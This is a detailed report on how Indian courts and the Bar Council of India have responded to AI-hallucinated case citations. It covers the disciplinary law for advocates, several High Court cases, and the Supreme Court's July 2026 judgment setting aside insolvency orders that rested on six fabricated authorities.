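# The Indian Supreme Court's July 2026 direction to the Bar Council of India on AI-fabricated precedents

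## How advocates are disciplined in India and how false precedents reach courts

On 2 July 2026 the Supreme Court of India set aside two insolvency rulings because they rested on precedents made up by an AI system. In that judgment, *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the Court held that an advocate (a lawyer enrolled to practise in Indian courts) commits misconduct by citing AI-generated judgments without verifying them. It also directed the Bar Council of India (BCI), the national regulator of advocates, to form a committee, frame a guiding principle against the practice and prescribe disciplinary action for breaches.

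### Precedents and citations

India inherited the common law from Britain, including the practice of treating earlier judgments as law. Article 141 of the Constitution makes the law declared by the Supreme Court binding on every other court, and a High Court's rulings bind the courts below it. The binding part of a judgment is the *ratio*, the reasoning that the court needed to reach its result. When an advocate produces a Supreme Court judgment directly on the point, a trial judge is therefore all but bound to follow it, and a forged judgment has the same effect until somebody looks it up.

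A citation tells readers where to find a judgment. In (2018) 16 SCC 228, the volume is the sixteenth for 2018, SCC stands for *Supreme Court Cases*, a commercial series of law reports, and the judgment starts on page 228. Anyone with that volume, or with a subscription to the publisher's database, SCC Online, can find *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty* there. The same judgment can have several citations. The July 2026 judgment is 2026 INSC 668 in the Court's own numbering, which does not depend on any publisher, and 2026 SCC OnLine SC 1258 in the database. SCC Times' *Supreme Court on AI hallucinated judgments and fake citations* (2026) uses the database citation. A proper check means confirming that the citation exists, that it leads to a case with the right name, and that the quoted words appear in the judgment.

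### Why language models invent cases

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. Its training text contains a great many legal citations in the same format, so it can easily produce a new one with plausible party names, a year, a volume number and a page. Unless a developer has connected the model to a case-law database, nothing in that process checks whether a judgment exists at that citation. Fabricated citations produced this way are called hallucinations. *Phantom Precedents*, an article on the Indian legal blog Law and Other Things, attributes them to systems with "no internal concept of truth", but the explanation doesn't require so broad a claim, because a model can write a citation without consulting any source.

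Training a model on legal text does not prevent this. Sudipto Ghosh, who built InLegalLLaMA, a model for Indian law, told Pandit and Zaffar (2026), in *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern*, that systems like his can still produce confident, wrong output if people use them without verification. When the regulator of solicitors in England approved Garfield Law, an AI-driven law firm, in 2025, it noted that the firm's system would not be able to propose case law, because the regulator regarded that as a high-risk area for language models.

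### Three forms of fabrication

The simplest kind of false precedent is an invented case. The tribunal ruling that the Supreme Court set aside in July relied on *ICICI Bank Ltd. v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate Ltd.*, (2019) 16 SCC 528, and the Court found that no such citation exists. A database search is enough to expose an invented case.

Sometimes the citation is real and the case name is wrong. The tribunal cited 2020 SCC OnLine SC 341 as a State Bank of India case, when that address belongs to *M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki*. Anyone who opens the judgment sees the mismatch at once, though a person who only confirms that the number is live will miss it. An honest typing slip can produce the same mismatch, so a wrong name alone is weak evidence of fabrication. (Here the quoted paragraph did not exist either.)

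The third form, an invented passage attributed to a genuine case, is the hardest to catch. *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty* is a real judgment and the tribunal cited it correctly, but the paragraph it quoted does not appear in the judgment. Checking the case name and citation would therefore reveal nothing wrong. *Phantom Precedents* says it is nearly impossible to establish that a passage is absent without reading the whole judgment. This is slightly overstated, because an exact-phrase search of the full text will expose a made-up quotation in seconds, and the same article proposes software that would run such a search on every electronic filing. But a phrase search doesn't help when an advocate paraphrases what a case supposedly held, and people have little reason to run one when a familiar case is cited correctly.

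### How a false precedent gets through

Courts mostly accept citations without checking them. In the July judgment, the Supreme Court of India observed that courts and tribunals "implicitly trust lawyers" on precedents, and asked readers to imagine the hardship of authenticating every one. In a district court, according to Law and Other Things, a clerk stamps the filing and places it in the case file, and nobody confirms that the cited cases exist. The article cites a study of more than 1,700 district courts that found a median workload of 4,270 cases per judge per year, or 14 to 17 minutes a case by the article's calculation. District courts hold over 43 million of India's roughly 49 million pending cases, and most of the people involved cannot afford to appeal. Some checking does happen now. Chief Justice Surya Kant has remarked from the bench that AI is adding to the courts' work because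 staff must verify that citations exist.

A false precedent can enter a case without an advocate citing it. Judges and tribunal members do their own research, and in the July case the bank swore that its counsel had never cited the false authorities. The bar cannot discipline judges or tribunal members for relying on such precedents, because the statute behind its disciplinary system covers only advocates.

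### Who regulates advocates

That statute is the Advocates Act, 1961 (India Code's *The Advocates Act, 1961* (1961) is the official text). Under it, State Bar Councils, some of which cover several states, admit advocates, keep the roll of their names and decide misconduct cases against them. The BCI sets standards of professional conduct and the procedure for disciplinary committees, and supervises the State Bar Councils. The profession largely disciplines itself, because advocates elect most members of their State Bar Council and each council elects one member of the BCI. The government's two senior law officers also sit on the BCI.

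An advocate enrolled in any state has the right to practise in every court in India. However, only an advocate-on-record, who has qualified under the Supreme Court's own rules, may file a case in that court, and that advocate is responsible for what the filing contains.

The number of advocates this system covers is uncertain. The Law Ministry told the upper house of Parliament that there were 2,013,081 registered advocates, according to LatestLaws' *Only 20 lakhs advocates are registered in India* (a lakh is 100,000). An accountancy blog's post, *India Has 2 million Lawyers But Are We Using Talent Well?*, dates that figure to August 2023. The Department of Legal Affairs had given 1,639,105 in November 2019, and in April 2026 Pandit and Zaffar wrote of roughly 1.8 million, fewer than the ministry had already reported. The 2019 total was the sum of reports from the State Bar Councils, and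 the rolls have included people who do not practise and some who never earned a law degree. *Aadhaar-like registry to weed out fake lawyers*, by Roy, reports that in June 2026 the Bar Association of India asked the Supreme Court for a central digital register. On the ministry's figures, the State Bar Council in Uttar Pradesh is responsible for 400,016 advocates, about a fifth of the country's total.

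### From complaint to penalty

A disciplinary case normally begins at the State Bar Council that holds the advocate's name on its roll. Section 35 of the Act lets the council act "on receipt of a complaint or otherwise", so either a client's letter or a court's referral can prompt a case. The council must first have "reason to believe" that the advocate is guilty of "professional or other misconduct", and it must then send the case to a disciplinary committee. The Act does not define misconduct, so it is arguable whether carelessness alone qualifies.

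The council elects two of the committee's three members from its own ranks and co-opts the third from outside, an advocate of at least ten years' standing. The committee must notify the advocate accused of misconduct and the state government's chief lawyer, the Advocate-General, and give both a hearing. It can summon witnesses, examine them on oath and demand documents, much as a civil court can. But it cannot require a judge to attend unless the High Court above that judge agrees. This could matter for false citations, because the obvious witness is the judge who received them, though presumably the judge's written order will usually do instead.

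After the hearing, Section 35 gives the committee four options:

- dismiss the complaint;
- reprimand the advocate;
- suspend the advocate from practice for whatever period it thinks fit;
- remove the advocate's name from the roll.

The disciplinary committee cannot fine an advocate, although it may make an order about the costs of its proceedings. A suspended advocate cannot practise in any court in India, and the council records any reprimand or suspension against the advocate's name on the roll.

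Section 36B gives the State Bar Council's disciplinary committee one year to finish a case, counted from the day the council received the complaint or started the case itself. If the committee misses that deadline, the case passes to the BCI, which has no deadline under the section. Under Section 36, the BCI's disciplinary committee can also take over a pending case earlier, on its own initiative, on a State Bar Council's report or at the request of any interested person. Section 36 does not let it open a new case against an advocate on a State roll. The BCI has to rely on the State Bar Council for that, though Section 48B lets it issue directions that the State Bar Council must obey.

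An advocate who loses has sixty days to appeal to the BCI under Section 37, and then another sixty to appeal to the Supreme Court under Section 38. The Advocate-General can appeal too. Either appeal body can increase the penalty, but only after giving the advocate a hearing. The original penalty stays in force during the appeal unless the appeal body suspends it. High Courts have no role in these appeals.

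In a separate ruling in July 2026, the Supreme Court ordered the BCI to audit the performance of its own disciplinary system and those of the State Bar Councils (Mittal, 8 July 2026, *Supreme Court Directs Bar Council Of India To Audit Disciplinary System*).

### The power to make rules

Section 49 allows the BCI to make rules on the standards of conduct that advocates must observe, but these have no effect until the Chief Justice of India approves them. The BCI can also make rules setting out "general principles for guidance of State Bar Councils", which the section does not require the Chief Justice to approve. Whether a new norm on AI needs approval therefore depends on which kind of rule the BCI uses. No rule could add a fine to the penalties, because the Act fixes the list and the BCI's rules are subordinate to it.

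Before July, lawyers disagreed about whether the profession needed new rules. *At the crossroads* (2026), an article by the large Indian law firm AZB & Partners, noted that the Act and the BCI's existing rules oblige advocates not to mislead the court, but found a "concerning lacuna" on AI tools. The BCI took the opposite view in an answer to a parliamentary question, reported in Choudhury's *Can lawyers face action for AI-generated fake citations?* It said that advocates are already responsible for everything they file and that Sections 35 and 36 already cover false citations: "The machine neither signs the pleading nor owes duties to the court." Both views can be right, because a general duty of honesty is enough to bring a charge but does not specify how much checking an advocate must do.

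### What a court can do by itself

A judge who finds a false citation can act without waiting for a Bar Council. The court can order a party, or sometimes the advocate personally, to pay costs. It can also refer the advocate to the State Bar Council. In a serious case, it can punish for contempt of court, for which the Contempt of Courts Act, 1971 allows up to six months in prison and a fine of up to 2,000 rupees.

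Contempt is poorly suited to punishing carelessness, at least in English experience. In *Cork v. Smith* (2026), which the Supreme Court described in a footnote to its July judgment, the law firm Pinsent Masons put a fabricated statutory quotation before the English High Court. The judge publicly admonished the firm but did not begin contempt proceedings, because he saw no deliberate dishonesty.

No court can use its contempt power to take away an advocate's licence. The Supreme Court of India settled this in *Supreme Court Bar Association v. Union of India* (1998), overruling its own earlier decision. Three years before, it had convicted V.C. Mishra, who held a very senior position in the BCI, of contempt, suspended his licence and given him a suspended prison sentence. The 1998 bench called his conduct "atrocious" but held that the Court had no power to suspend his licence for contempt.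 A contempt case decides, by a summary procedure, whether someone has interfered with justice. Professional misconduct is a separate charge, which the Advocates Act assigns to the Bar Councils under a procedure nearly as elaborate as a trial. Article 142 of the Constitution, which lets the Supreme Court do "complete justice" in a case before it, did not permit the judges to skip that procedure.

The 1998 judgment left courts some lesser measures. A court may refuse to hear an advocate who is in contempt until the advocate has made amends. The Supreme Court may withdraw a lawyer's status as advocate-on-record, since it grants that status. Neither step stops the person from practising elsewhere. High Courts can also set conditions for appearing before them under Section 34 of the Act. The Madras High Court made rules for debarring advocates, but a challenger argued that debarment as a disciplinary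 measure fell outside Section 34. In *R. Muthukrishnan*, the Supreme Court of India (2019) struck the rules down.

The only way around the Bar Councils is through the Supreme Court. If a council fails to act on a referral, the 1998 judgment allows the Court to send for the record under Section 38 and punish the advocate itself. The Court did so in *Mahipal Singh Rana* (2016), suspending the licence of an Uttar Pradesh advocate whom the High Court had convicted of contempt. The Court had notified the BCI of the case in January 2006.

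## Fabricated precedents in Indian courts up to June 2026

Before the Supreme Court took up fabricated precedents in 2026, High Courts dealt with them case by case, with no common rule on the consequences.

### Delhi and Bombay

On 25 September 2025 the Greenopolis Welfare Association, a homebuyers' group, asked the Delhi High Court to overturn three orders that a trial court had made over the previous week. Opposing lawyers had looked up the precedents in its petition. According to ThePrint, two of these lawyers, Sanjoy Ghose and N. Hariharan, told Justice Girish Kathpalia that the petition showed signs of ChatGPT use. Partway through his argument, the association's counsel asked to withdraw the petition, and the judge agreed.

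The official record, the Delhi High Court's *Greenopolis Welfare Association (GWA) versus Narender Singh and Ors* (2025), is two paragraphs long. Justice Kathpalia noted the opposing lawyers' statement that some of the precedents "do not even exist" and that others lacked the quoted portions. He also noted that the lawyers would "take appropriate steps". He made no finding of his own, did not mention AI, imposed no costs and referred no one to a Bar Council. Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court allows plea to be withdrawn* reports the respondents' allegation that a chatbot had invented the extracts. The withdrawal ended the case before anyone had to explain who drafted the petition or how.

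Eleven days later the Bombay High Court dealt with false precedents that a government official had introduced. A tax officer at the National Faceless Assessment Centre, which assesses taxpayers without meeting them, had put the income of a company called KMG Wires at Rs 27.91 crore (a crore is ten million). The company had declared Rs 3.09 crore. To justify adding certain unsecured loans to its income, the officer relied on three decisions that, in the judges' words, "do not exist at all", as Bar and Bench's *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer* reports. (The same article calls the Rs 27.91 crore a tax demand, but it was the assessed income.)

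The tax department conceded that it could not find the cases. It called the references an error that an assessing officer had since corrected, and maintained that the additions to the company's income were still right. LiveLaw's *'Don't Blindly Trust AI'; Bombay High Court Quashes Income Tax Assessment* (2025) reports that Justices B.P. Colabawalla and Amit Jamsandekar rejected this defence, quashed the assessment, the tax demand and a penalty notice, and told the officer to start again. If the department wants to rely on any judgment this time, it must give the company at least seven days' notice. That is probably the most useful part of the ruling, because the company has the strongest motive to check the cases and will now have time to do so.

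*KMG Wires* is weaker authority than the headlines suggested for the idea that a false precedent alone is enough to undo a decision. The officer had also disallowed purchases of about Rs 2.16 crore because the supplier had supposedly ignored a notice, although the supplier had replied with documents. The officer had not shown the company how the loan figure was calculated either. *KMG Wires Pvt. Ltd. v. NFAC (Bombay High Court)* (2025), itatonline's summary for tax practitioners, treats all of this together as a gross violation of natural justice, the rule that a decision-maker must hear the affected person fairly. The source of the three cases also remained unproved. The judges discussed them as AI output but said it was for the officer to show where they came from.

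Other taxpayers have made similar complaints. Taxmann's *HC Warns Authorities Against Blind Reliance on AI-Generated Judgments* describes a taxpayer's challenge to a commissioner's order that allegedly relied on non-existent or irrelevant citations. The taxpayer also asked the court to prescribe guidelines for officials who decide cases. In a dispute over goods and services tax, the Delhi High Court told tax departments that they must take full responsibility for any citation they obtain from AI software (summarized in itatonline's *MS J M Jain Prop Sh Jeetmal Choraria versus Union of India*).

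### Costs against a company director

On 7 January 2026 the Bombay High Court imposed costs of ₹50,000 over a false citation in *Deepak v. Heart & Soul Entertainment Ltd*, a 2009 petition about possession of a flat. The company's director, Mohammed Yasin, argued its case himself and filed written submissions. Bar and Bench's *Bombay High Court imposes ₹50,000 costs on litigant for unverified AI-generated submissions* reports that Justice M.M. Sathaye noticed tick-marks and repetitive phrasing, which he took as "give-away" features of ChatGPT or a similar tool. The submissions relied on a case called *Jyoti w/o Dinesh Tulsiani v. Elegant Associates* without giving a citation or attaching a copy, and neither the judge nor his law clerks could trace it.

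The bullet points and repetition are poor evidence of AI use, since many people write that way. The missing case is better evidence, though a litigant without a lawyer might also get a real case's name wrong.

Justice Sathaye accused Yasin of "dumping" machine-generated material on the court. He restored an earlier eviction order against the company and directed it to hand over the flat at once. He also ordered costs of Rs 50,000, payable within two weeks to the High Court employees' medical fund (SCC Online, *Bombay HC imposes Rs 50,000 costs on litigant for unverified AI-Generated Submissions*, 2026). He warned that an advocate who did the same might face the "even stricter action" of a referral to the Bar Council (LiveLaw, *Bombay High Court Pulls Litigant For 'Dumping' On It Unverified, AI-Generated Submissions*).

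Yasin took the matter to the Supreme Court, objecting only to the High Court's remarks about him and the non-existent judgment, which he said he had never cited. Justices Rajesh Bindal and Vijay Bishnoi declined to decide whether he had. In their order of 20 March, *Heart and Soul Entertainment Ltd. versus Deepak S/o Shivkumar Bahry* (2026), they removed the remarks "as a matter of indulgence". They also observed that "this menace is rampant in all Courts now", in India and throughout the world.

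Nobody decided whether Yasin had cited the case, but the criticism of him was removed from a judgment that had become one of the better-known Indian warnings about AI. The order does not mention the Rs 50,000, and since he did not press any other objection, the costs presumably stood. The only penalty in these three High Court cases therefore fell on the side that had no lawyer. The judge in *Greenopolis* imposed none, although advocates had put the false authorities before the court.

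### Warnings from the Supreme Court bench

Supreme Court judges started raising the subject in open court in February 2026, though one dispute over false citations, *Deepak Raheja v. Omkara*, had been before the Court since December 2025. On 13 February, Justices B.V. Nagarathna and Ujjal Bhuyan learned that a petition before them cited fake judgments. They dismissed it and cautioned lawyers generally (Shrivastava, 2026, *Lawyer Has Duty To Cross-Verify*). The bench said AI had given both lawyers and judges an additional duty to check whether a judgment was real.

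Four days later Justice Nagarathna was sitting with Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justice Joymalya Bagchi. The Siasat Daily notes that the case concerned an academic, Roop Rekha Verma, who wanted guidelines on political speeches. When the discussion turned to drafting, Justice Nagarathna said she had recently come across a citation to "Mercy v. Mankind", a case that never existed. The Chief Justice said something similar had happened in Justice Dipankar Datta's court, where it was "not one" but a series of such judgments.

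Justice Nagarathna then raised the problem of false quotations from real cases, which she said added to the burden on judges. Justice Bagchi complained more broadly that petitions for leave to appeal often consist of little more than quotations from judgments, and he recalled an earlier generation of advocates whose pleadings were short and original. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Raises Concerns Over Lawyers Using AI-Generated Fake Citations* (2026) has the fullest account of the exchange.

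The Chief Justice went further than his colleagues. LiveLaw quotes him as calling it "absolutely uncalled for" that some lawyers had started using AI to draft, which sounds like an objection to AI drafting as such. He was speaking from the bench, so there is no official text to settle what he meant, and press reports of his wording differ. Business Standard's *Supreme Court flags rising use of unverified AI inputs in court filings* gives his opening words as "We have been alarmingly told", where LiveLaw has "We are alarmed to reflect". Such remarks are not binding. An advocate reading the newspapers that week would have learned that the judges were annoyed, but not how they expected lawyers to verify citations or what the penalty was for failing to do so.

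### A trial judge's four authorities

The case that led the Supreme Court to examine the question properly began as a property dispute in Vijayawada, Andhra Pradesh. In 2019, Sure Mallikarjuna Rao and another plaintiff sued for a permanent injunction against Gummadi Usha Rani and another defendant. In December 2024, the state's High Court told the trial court to appoint an advocate commissioner, a lawyer whom a court sends to inspect a property and report back. The commissioner was to determine, with a surveyor's help, whether the land in the suit fell within a plot the first defendant had bought in 1989.

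The commissioner reported in July 2025. The defendants asked the trial court to strike the report down, alleging that the commissioner had colluded with the plaintiffs and had not used a surveyor. On 19 August the trial judge refused. She reasoned that such a report is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest, that bare allegations of collusion prove nothing, and that the defendants could cross-examine at trial. She referred to four authorities:

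- *Subramani v. M. Natarajan*, (2013) 14 SCC 95;
- *Chidambaram Pillai v. SAL Ramasamy*, (1071) 2 SCC 68;
- *Lakshmi Devi v. K. Prabha*, (2006) 5 SCC 551;
- *Gajanan v. Ramdas*, (2015) 6 SCC 223.

None of them exists. The year in the *Chidambaram Pillai* citation is nearly nine centuries before India had a Supreme Court. It may only be a typing error for 1971, but it should have prompted someone to check the citation.

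The defendants went to the Andhra Pradesh High Court, where their counsel said he could not find the rulings by citation or party name. On 26 September 2025, the day after the *Greenopolis* hearing, Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari called for an explanation from the trial judge. She reported that she had used an AI tool for the first time and had put the four references it displayed in her order, believing them to be genuine. She searched the law journals and official databases only after the High Court's query, and found nothing. She said she had not meant to mislead anyone and would check citations more carefully in future.

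Justice Tilhari accepted this report and described it in the Andhra Pradesh High Court's *Civil Revision Petition No* 2487 of 2025. The judge's own explanation rules out the claim in some later coverage, such as Shrivastava's (2026) *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments*, that a litigant had cited the judgments to the trial court. The leading Indian case on fabricated precedents before July 2026 therefore involved no misconduct by an advocate.

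### The High Court rules on the merits

Justice Tilhari took the general problem seriously and discussed two English cases from 2025 at length. In the first, a man appealing against a decision of the solicitors' regulator relied on a long list of authorities. The regulator said it could not find 27 of them, though the English judge thought two of those criticisms unfair. The man denied using AI and said he had searched Google, but eventually admitted that he had checked none of the cases. In the second, a claim for £89.4 million against two Qatari banking companies, the claimant's side put 45 citations before the court. Eighteen of the cases did not exist, and many of the rest did not contain the quoted words or support the argument.

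He also said that fictitious authorities make opponents spend money exposing them, waste judges' time, and may deprive litigants of the benefit of real precedents that nobody looked for. They also damage the reputations of the courts whose names appear on the invented judgments. He urged trial courts to prefer "actual intelligence over artificial intelligence".

On 21 January 2026, the Andhra Pradesh High Court held that non-existent citations do not by themselves invalidate an order. The order stands if the judge stated the law correctly and applied it correctly to the facts, but a higher court can set it aside if reliance on AI led the judge to a wrong legal principle or to a wrong application of a right one. Justice Tilhari then tested the Vijayawada order against genuine Supreme Court judgments, chiefly *Bandhua Mukti Morcha* (1984) and *M.P. Rajya Tilhan Utpadak Sahakari Sangh* (2022).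 Under these judgments, a commissioner's report is an aid that does not bind the court, and the parties may contest it. The trial judge had said much the same, so Justice Tilhari dismissed the defendants' petition without costs.

This approach has a fair amount in its favour. The defendants had lost nothing permanent, since they could still challenge the report at trial. Sending the matter back would probably have produced the same order with better citations, and further delayed a suit already more than six years old. Appeal courts routinely uphold decisions that reach the right result for a bad reason, and misciting a genuine case does not by itself invalidate the whole judgment.

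The objection is that the High Court supplied the missing authority after the event. The defendants were entitled to a decision by a judge who had considered the law, but they got an order with four invented sources and the High Court's defence of it five months later. The trial judge's explanation, as Justice Tilhari summarised it, also covered only the citations. His account leaves open whether the tool had suggested the legal propositions too, which matters more if the worry is about machines doing the judging. The two English cases could not help him here, because both concerned people who cite false authorities to a court, not a court that had used them in its own decision.

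The Andhra Pradesh ruling did not directly conflict with *KMG Wires*. Both would allow a court to set aside a decision that cited false authorities if it also had a real defect in law or procedure, and the tax assessment in *KMG Wires* had several. But the Andhra Pradesh test gives decision-makers little reason to check their citations, because failing to check has no consequence if the decision applies the law correctly.

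### The order of 27 February 2026

The defendants petitioned the Supreme Court for special leave to appeal, which is discretionary permission to bring a case there. The petition came before Justices P.S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe on 27 February. Unlike Justice Tilhari, they started with how the trial court had reached its decision rather than with the decision itself. In *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026), they wrote that the trial court's process made the case one of "considerable institutional concern". On that view, it does not matter much whether the trial judge was right about commissioners' reports.

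They said that a decision based on non-existent judgments "is not an error in the decision making". "It would be a misconduct," they wrote, "and legal consequence shall follow." The distinction matters because a higher court corrects an error on appeal, usually with no effect on the judge who made it, while misconduct exposes a person to discipline.

The two judges did not say whose misconduct it was, whether an honest mistake by a first-time user counted, or what the legal consequence would be. A trial judge had made the decision. Under Article 235 of the Constitution, the High Court controls the judges of the lower courts, and it had already accepted her explanation. The bench made the declaration at the first hearing, with counsel for only one side in court, and said in the same paragraph that it needed to examine the issue in more detail. The declaration is best read as a statement of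 the bench's provisional view.

The rest of the order was procedural. The judges:

- barred the trial court from proceeding on the commissioner's report while the petition was pending, which gave the defendants for the moment most of what they had wanted;
- issued notice, meaning a formal call to respond, to the plaintiffs, the Attorney General, the Solicitor General and the BCI;
- appointed Shyam Divan, a senior advocate, as *amicus curiae*, a lawyer who assists the court without representing either side.

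The next hearing date was 10 March. The notice to the BCI is surprising because the BCI regulates advocates, and no advocate in the case was accused of anything. The bench evidently already meant to use the Vijayawada order to examine the whole problem, including false precedents that come from lawyers. When Justices Bindal and Bishnoi struck out the remarks about Yasin three weeks later, they mentioned that the Court was already considering the matter on its judicial side, most likely referring to this case.

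### The request of 5 May

At a hearing on 5 May 2026, the bench told Divan that its concern went beyond regulating AI to the responsibility of advocates who place synthetic judgments before a court. The judges observed that research at the judge's end can also turn up a case that does not exist, and asked where responsibility lies then. Shrivastava reports them saying that parties cannot simply rely on AI-generated material and apologise afterwards. They also said that they did not want to prohibit AI.

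They then turned to the BCI, whose counsel, Radhika Gautam, was in court. They asked it to set up a committee of experts, including people from outside the profession, and to file a report. Yadav's *After trial judge cites AI-generated judgment* quotes them as adding, "We are not passing any order." The request therefore depended on Gautam passing it on. The BCI had no written terms for the committee's membership or questions, and the Court had no order to enforce if nothing happened.

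This lightness may be due partly to other work already under way. Attorney General R. Venkataramani said he had suggestions but would first consult the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Divan suggested starting from the recommendations in a white paper on AI in the judiciary by the Supreme Court's Centre for Research and Planning. The bench said the Court's own AI committee was close to finishing draft regulations, which would then go out for public consultation. The draft regulations appeared in June.

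The judges also blamed AI systems' invention of cases on India's lack of "sovereign" language models, meaning ones built and controlled in the country, and said that reliance on open-source algorithms made hallucinations "invariable". This technical explanation is mistaken, since closed commercial systems hallucinate as well as open ones, and so do Indian models such as InLegalLLaMA. The judges' other idea, a sovereign database, makes more sense if it means a complete, searchable collection of judgments, because court clerks or software could then check citations against it.

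The bench fixed the next hearing for 26 May. It is unclear what happened in the case that day, as the legal press, which had covered the earlier hearings closely, does not appear to have reported a hearing. *Supreme Court Weekly Roundup* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that Justices Narasimha and Aradhe ruled in an arbitration dispute on 26 May, so they seem to have been sitting. By then a second set of false precedents had reached the Court. BasisPoint Insight's *Anil Ambani sues media houses, plea against Cockroach Janata Party, more* (2026) reported on 25 May that the Court was reviewing, on its administrative side, the false precedents in the Essel Infraprojects insolvency, the case that produced the July judgment.

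### The BCI's answer to Parliament

The BCI's views became public on 4 June 2026, in its answer to a parliamentary question about AI in the legal profession. Choudhury reports that the BCI does not prohibit AI, and that advocates may use it for preliminary research, help with drafting, polishing language, summaries, transcription, indexing records and spotting mistakes in a draft. This position is much more permissive than the Chief Justice's reported view in February that drafting with AI was uncalled for. It is also more realistic, because the regulator's members were already using AI to draft.

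The Bar Council of India (BCI) requires advocates to independently check every statute, precedent, quotation and legal proposition that an AI tool produces against an authoritative source before relying on it in court. It reasoned that the advocate answers for the tool's output because the tool is not enrolled, has no right to address a court and is subject to no discipline. The BCI also reminded advocates that their duty of confidentiality bars them from uploading privileged communications or case strategy to insecure platforms.

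To support its view that Sections 35 and 36 of the Advocates Act already suffice, the BCI listed the kinds of irresponsible AI use that could lead to proceedings, including false citations, breaches of confidentiality and "negligent pleadings". But a disciplinary committee might not accept that carelessness alone is misconduct, and an answer to a parliamentary question does not bind the committee. The February declaration in *Gummadi*, which the BCI cited, is not quite on point because it concerned a judge's decision, not an advocate's filing.

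The BCI added that it had the power to issue clarifications, guidance and professional standards on AI whenever required, but it did not announce any. In reporting the answer, Choudhury did not mention the expert committee that the bench had asked for a month earlier. Four weeks after that report, the same two Supreme Court of India judges put the demand for a committee in writing in the July judgment.

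## The July 2026 judgment and the six false authorities

The July judgment arose from a dispute over whether a company still had to honour its guarantee of another company's loan. In December 2013, Jammu and Kashmir Bank lent Rs 200 crore to Pan India Utilities Distribution Company. Essel Infraprojects, which belonged to the same business group, guaranteed repayment and mortgaged 196 acres at Gorai, in Mumbai, to the bank.

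By the following summer, Essel Infraprojects no longer owned the land. In April 2014 the Bombay High Court approved a demerger that moved the Gorai project to a subsidiary, and in June it approved the subsidiary's merger into a third group company, Pan India Infraprojects. When the bank renewed the loan in November 2017, it asked Pan India Infraprojects for a new mortgage and guarantee. The renewal letter did not mention the old guarantee. In March 2019 the borrower admitted defaulting, and in October the bank called on Essel Infraprojects to pay.

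Section 7 of the Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code, 2016 lets a lender ask the NCLT to put a defaulting company or a corporate guarantor into insolvency. If the tribunal admits the application, an insolvency professional takes over from the directors and a moratorium stops creditors from suing the company. The bank claimed Rs 87.43 crore, of which about Rs 70 crore was principal and nearly all the rest interest. The tribunal dismissed its application in March 2023 because State Bank of India had just put Essel Infraprojects into insolvency over a different guarantee. It revived the application in November, after the NCLAT had reversed the order State Bank obtained.

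Essel Infraprojects did not deny signing the guarantee, but argued that its liability had transferred with the land, first to the subsidiary and then to Pan India Infraprojects. It said the bank had accepted this by asking the new owner for a guarantee in 2017. The bank answered that only the liabilities of the Gorai project had transferred, and that the guarantee covered an unrelated loan to another borrower. It added that the 2017 letter left all existing terms unchanged. Sinha (2024), in *Jammu and Kashmir Bank Limited v. Essel Infraprojects Limited*, set out these arguments for a two-member bench of the NCLT in Mumbai, which admitted the bank's application on 28 August 2024.

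Pooja Ramesh Singh, one of the directors who lost their powers as a result, appealed. The NCLAT dismissed her appeal on 11 September 2025, relying on clause 8 of the guarantee, under which the guarantee would survive any absorption or amalgamation of the guarantor with another company. The clause fits the facts imperfectly, since Essel Infraprojects had split off a project rather than merged. Singh went to the Supreme Court, where Justices P.S. Narasimha and Atul S. Chandurkar called on the bank to respond and told both sides to leave matters as they stood. Their order of 22 September, *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd & Anr* (2025), is two sentences long and mentions no false authority.

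### What the judges found when they looked

Senior advocate Madhavi Divan, arguing Singh's appeal, began by telling the Court that the authorities the tribunal had relied on were fake and probably AI-generated. Nobody disputed that they were false. Justice Narasimha, now sitting with Justice Alok Aradhe, still had all six checked independently, and the Court listed the results in its judgment.

| Authority as the NCLT cited it | Paragraph of the NCLT's order | What the Supreme Court found |
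|---|---|---|
| *State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure Ltd.*, 2020 SCC OnLine SC 341 | 44 | Citation belongs to another case, *M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki*; the paragraph does not exist |
| *Everest Kento Cylinders Ltd. v. Union of India*, (2015) 2 SCC 1 | 45 | Correct citation; the paragraph does not exist |
| *ICICI Bank Ltd. v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate Ltd.*, (2019) 16 SCC 528 | 47 | No such citation |
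| *V.S. Dempo & Co. Ltd. v. Reliance Communications Ltd.*, (2021) 10 SCC 176 | 49 | No such citation |
| *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty & Anr.*, (2018) 16 SCC 228 | 51 | Correct citation; the paragraph does not exist |
| *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India*, (2022) 7 SCC 464 | 53 | No such citation |

A database search on the citations alone would have exposed four of the six false authorities. The list does not look odd at a glance because four of the case names include a bank, as a reader would expect of authorities on a guarantee.

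According to the NCLAT, the tribunal referred to the six false decisions when it ruled on the main point in dispute, holding that the guarantee survived the two Bombay High Court orders. That makes the case worse than the one from Vijayawada, where the trial judge cited invented cases for a proposition that genuine judgments already established.

### The bank's affidavit

The bank stated in an affidavit to the Supreme Court that its counsel had not cited the authorities "at the bar" and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The bank could testify to what its own advocates had done, but it is less clear how it knew what happened in the tribunal's chambers, and it had good reason to protect its lawyers. Its account is still plausible, because the only other party before the tribunal was Essel Infraprojects, which was unlikely to have supplied authorities against itself.

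The 2024 order gives some reason to want more than an affidavit, because parts of it appear to come straight from the parties' papers. In the summary of the company's case, Sinha writes that "we clearly demonstrated" a point at the oral hearing, and "we" can only mean the company. In the summary of the bank's case, the company's objections to a demand notice "are rejected", as if the tribunal had already ruled. The false authorities could therefore have come from a written submission as well as from a member's own research, and a statement about what counsel cited "at the bar" does not plainly cover written submissions.

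The Supreme Court recorded the affidavit and made no finding on it. The judgment contains no explanation from the two tribunal members, and it does not name the AI tool or the person who used it. The Andhra Pradesh High Court had done better by obtaining an explanation from the trial judge. The use of AI in the July case is an inference, though a safe one, because language models tend to attach non-existent paragraphs to real citations.

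*SC orders zero tolerance for AI-hallucinated legal precedents* (2026), a news agency report in Telangana Today, reports that the Court held that the source of the error did not lessen the damage. The judges did not write this, but it follows from their decision to set the orders aside without deciding who had introduced the false authorities.

### How the appeal tribunal missed them

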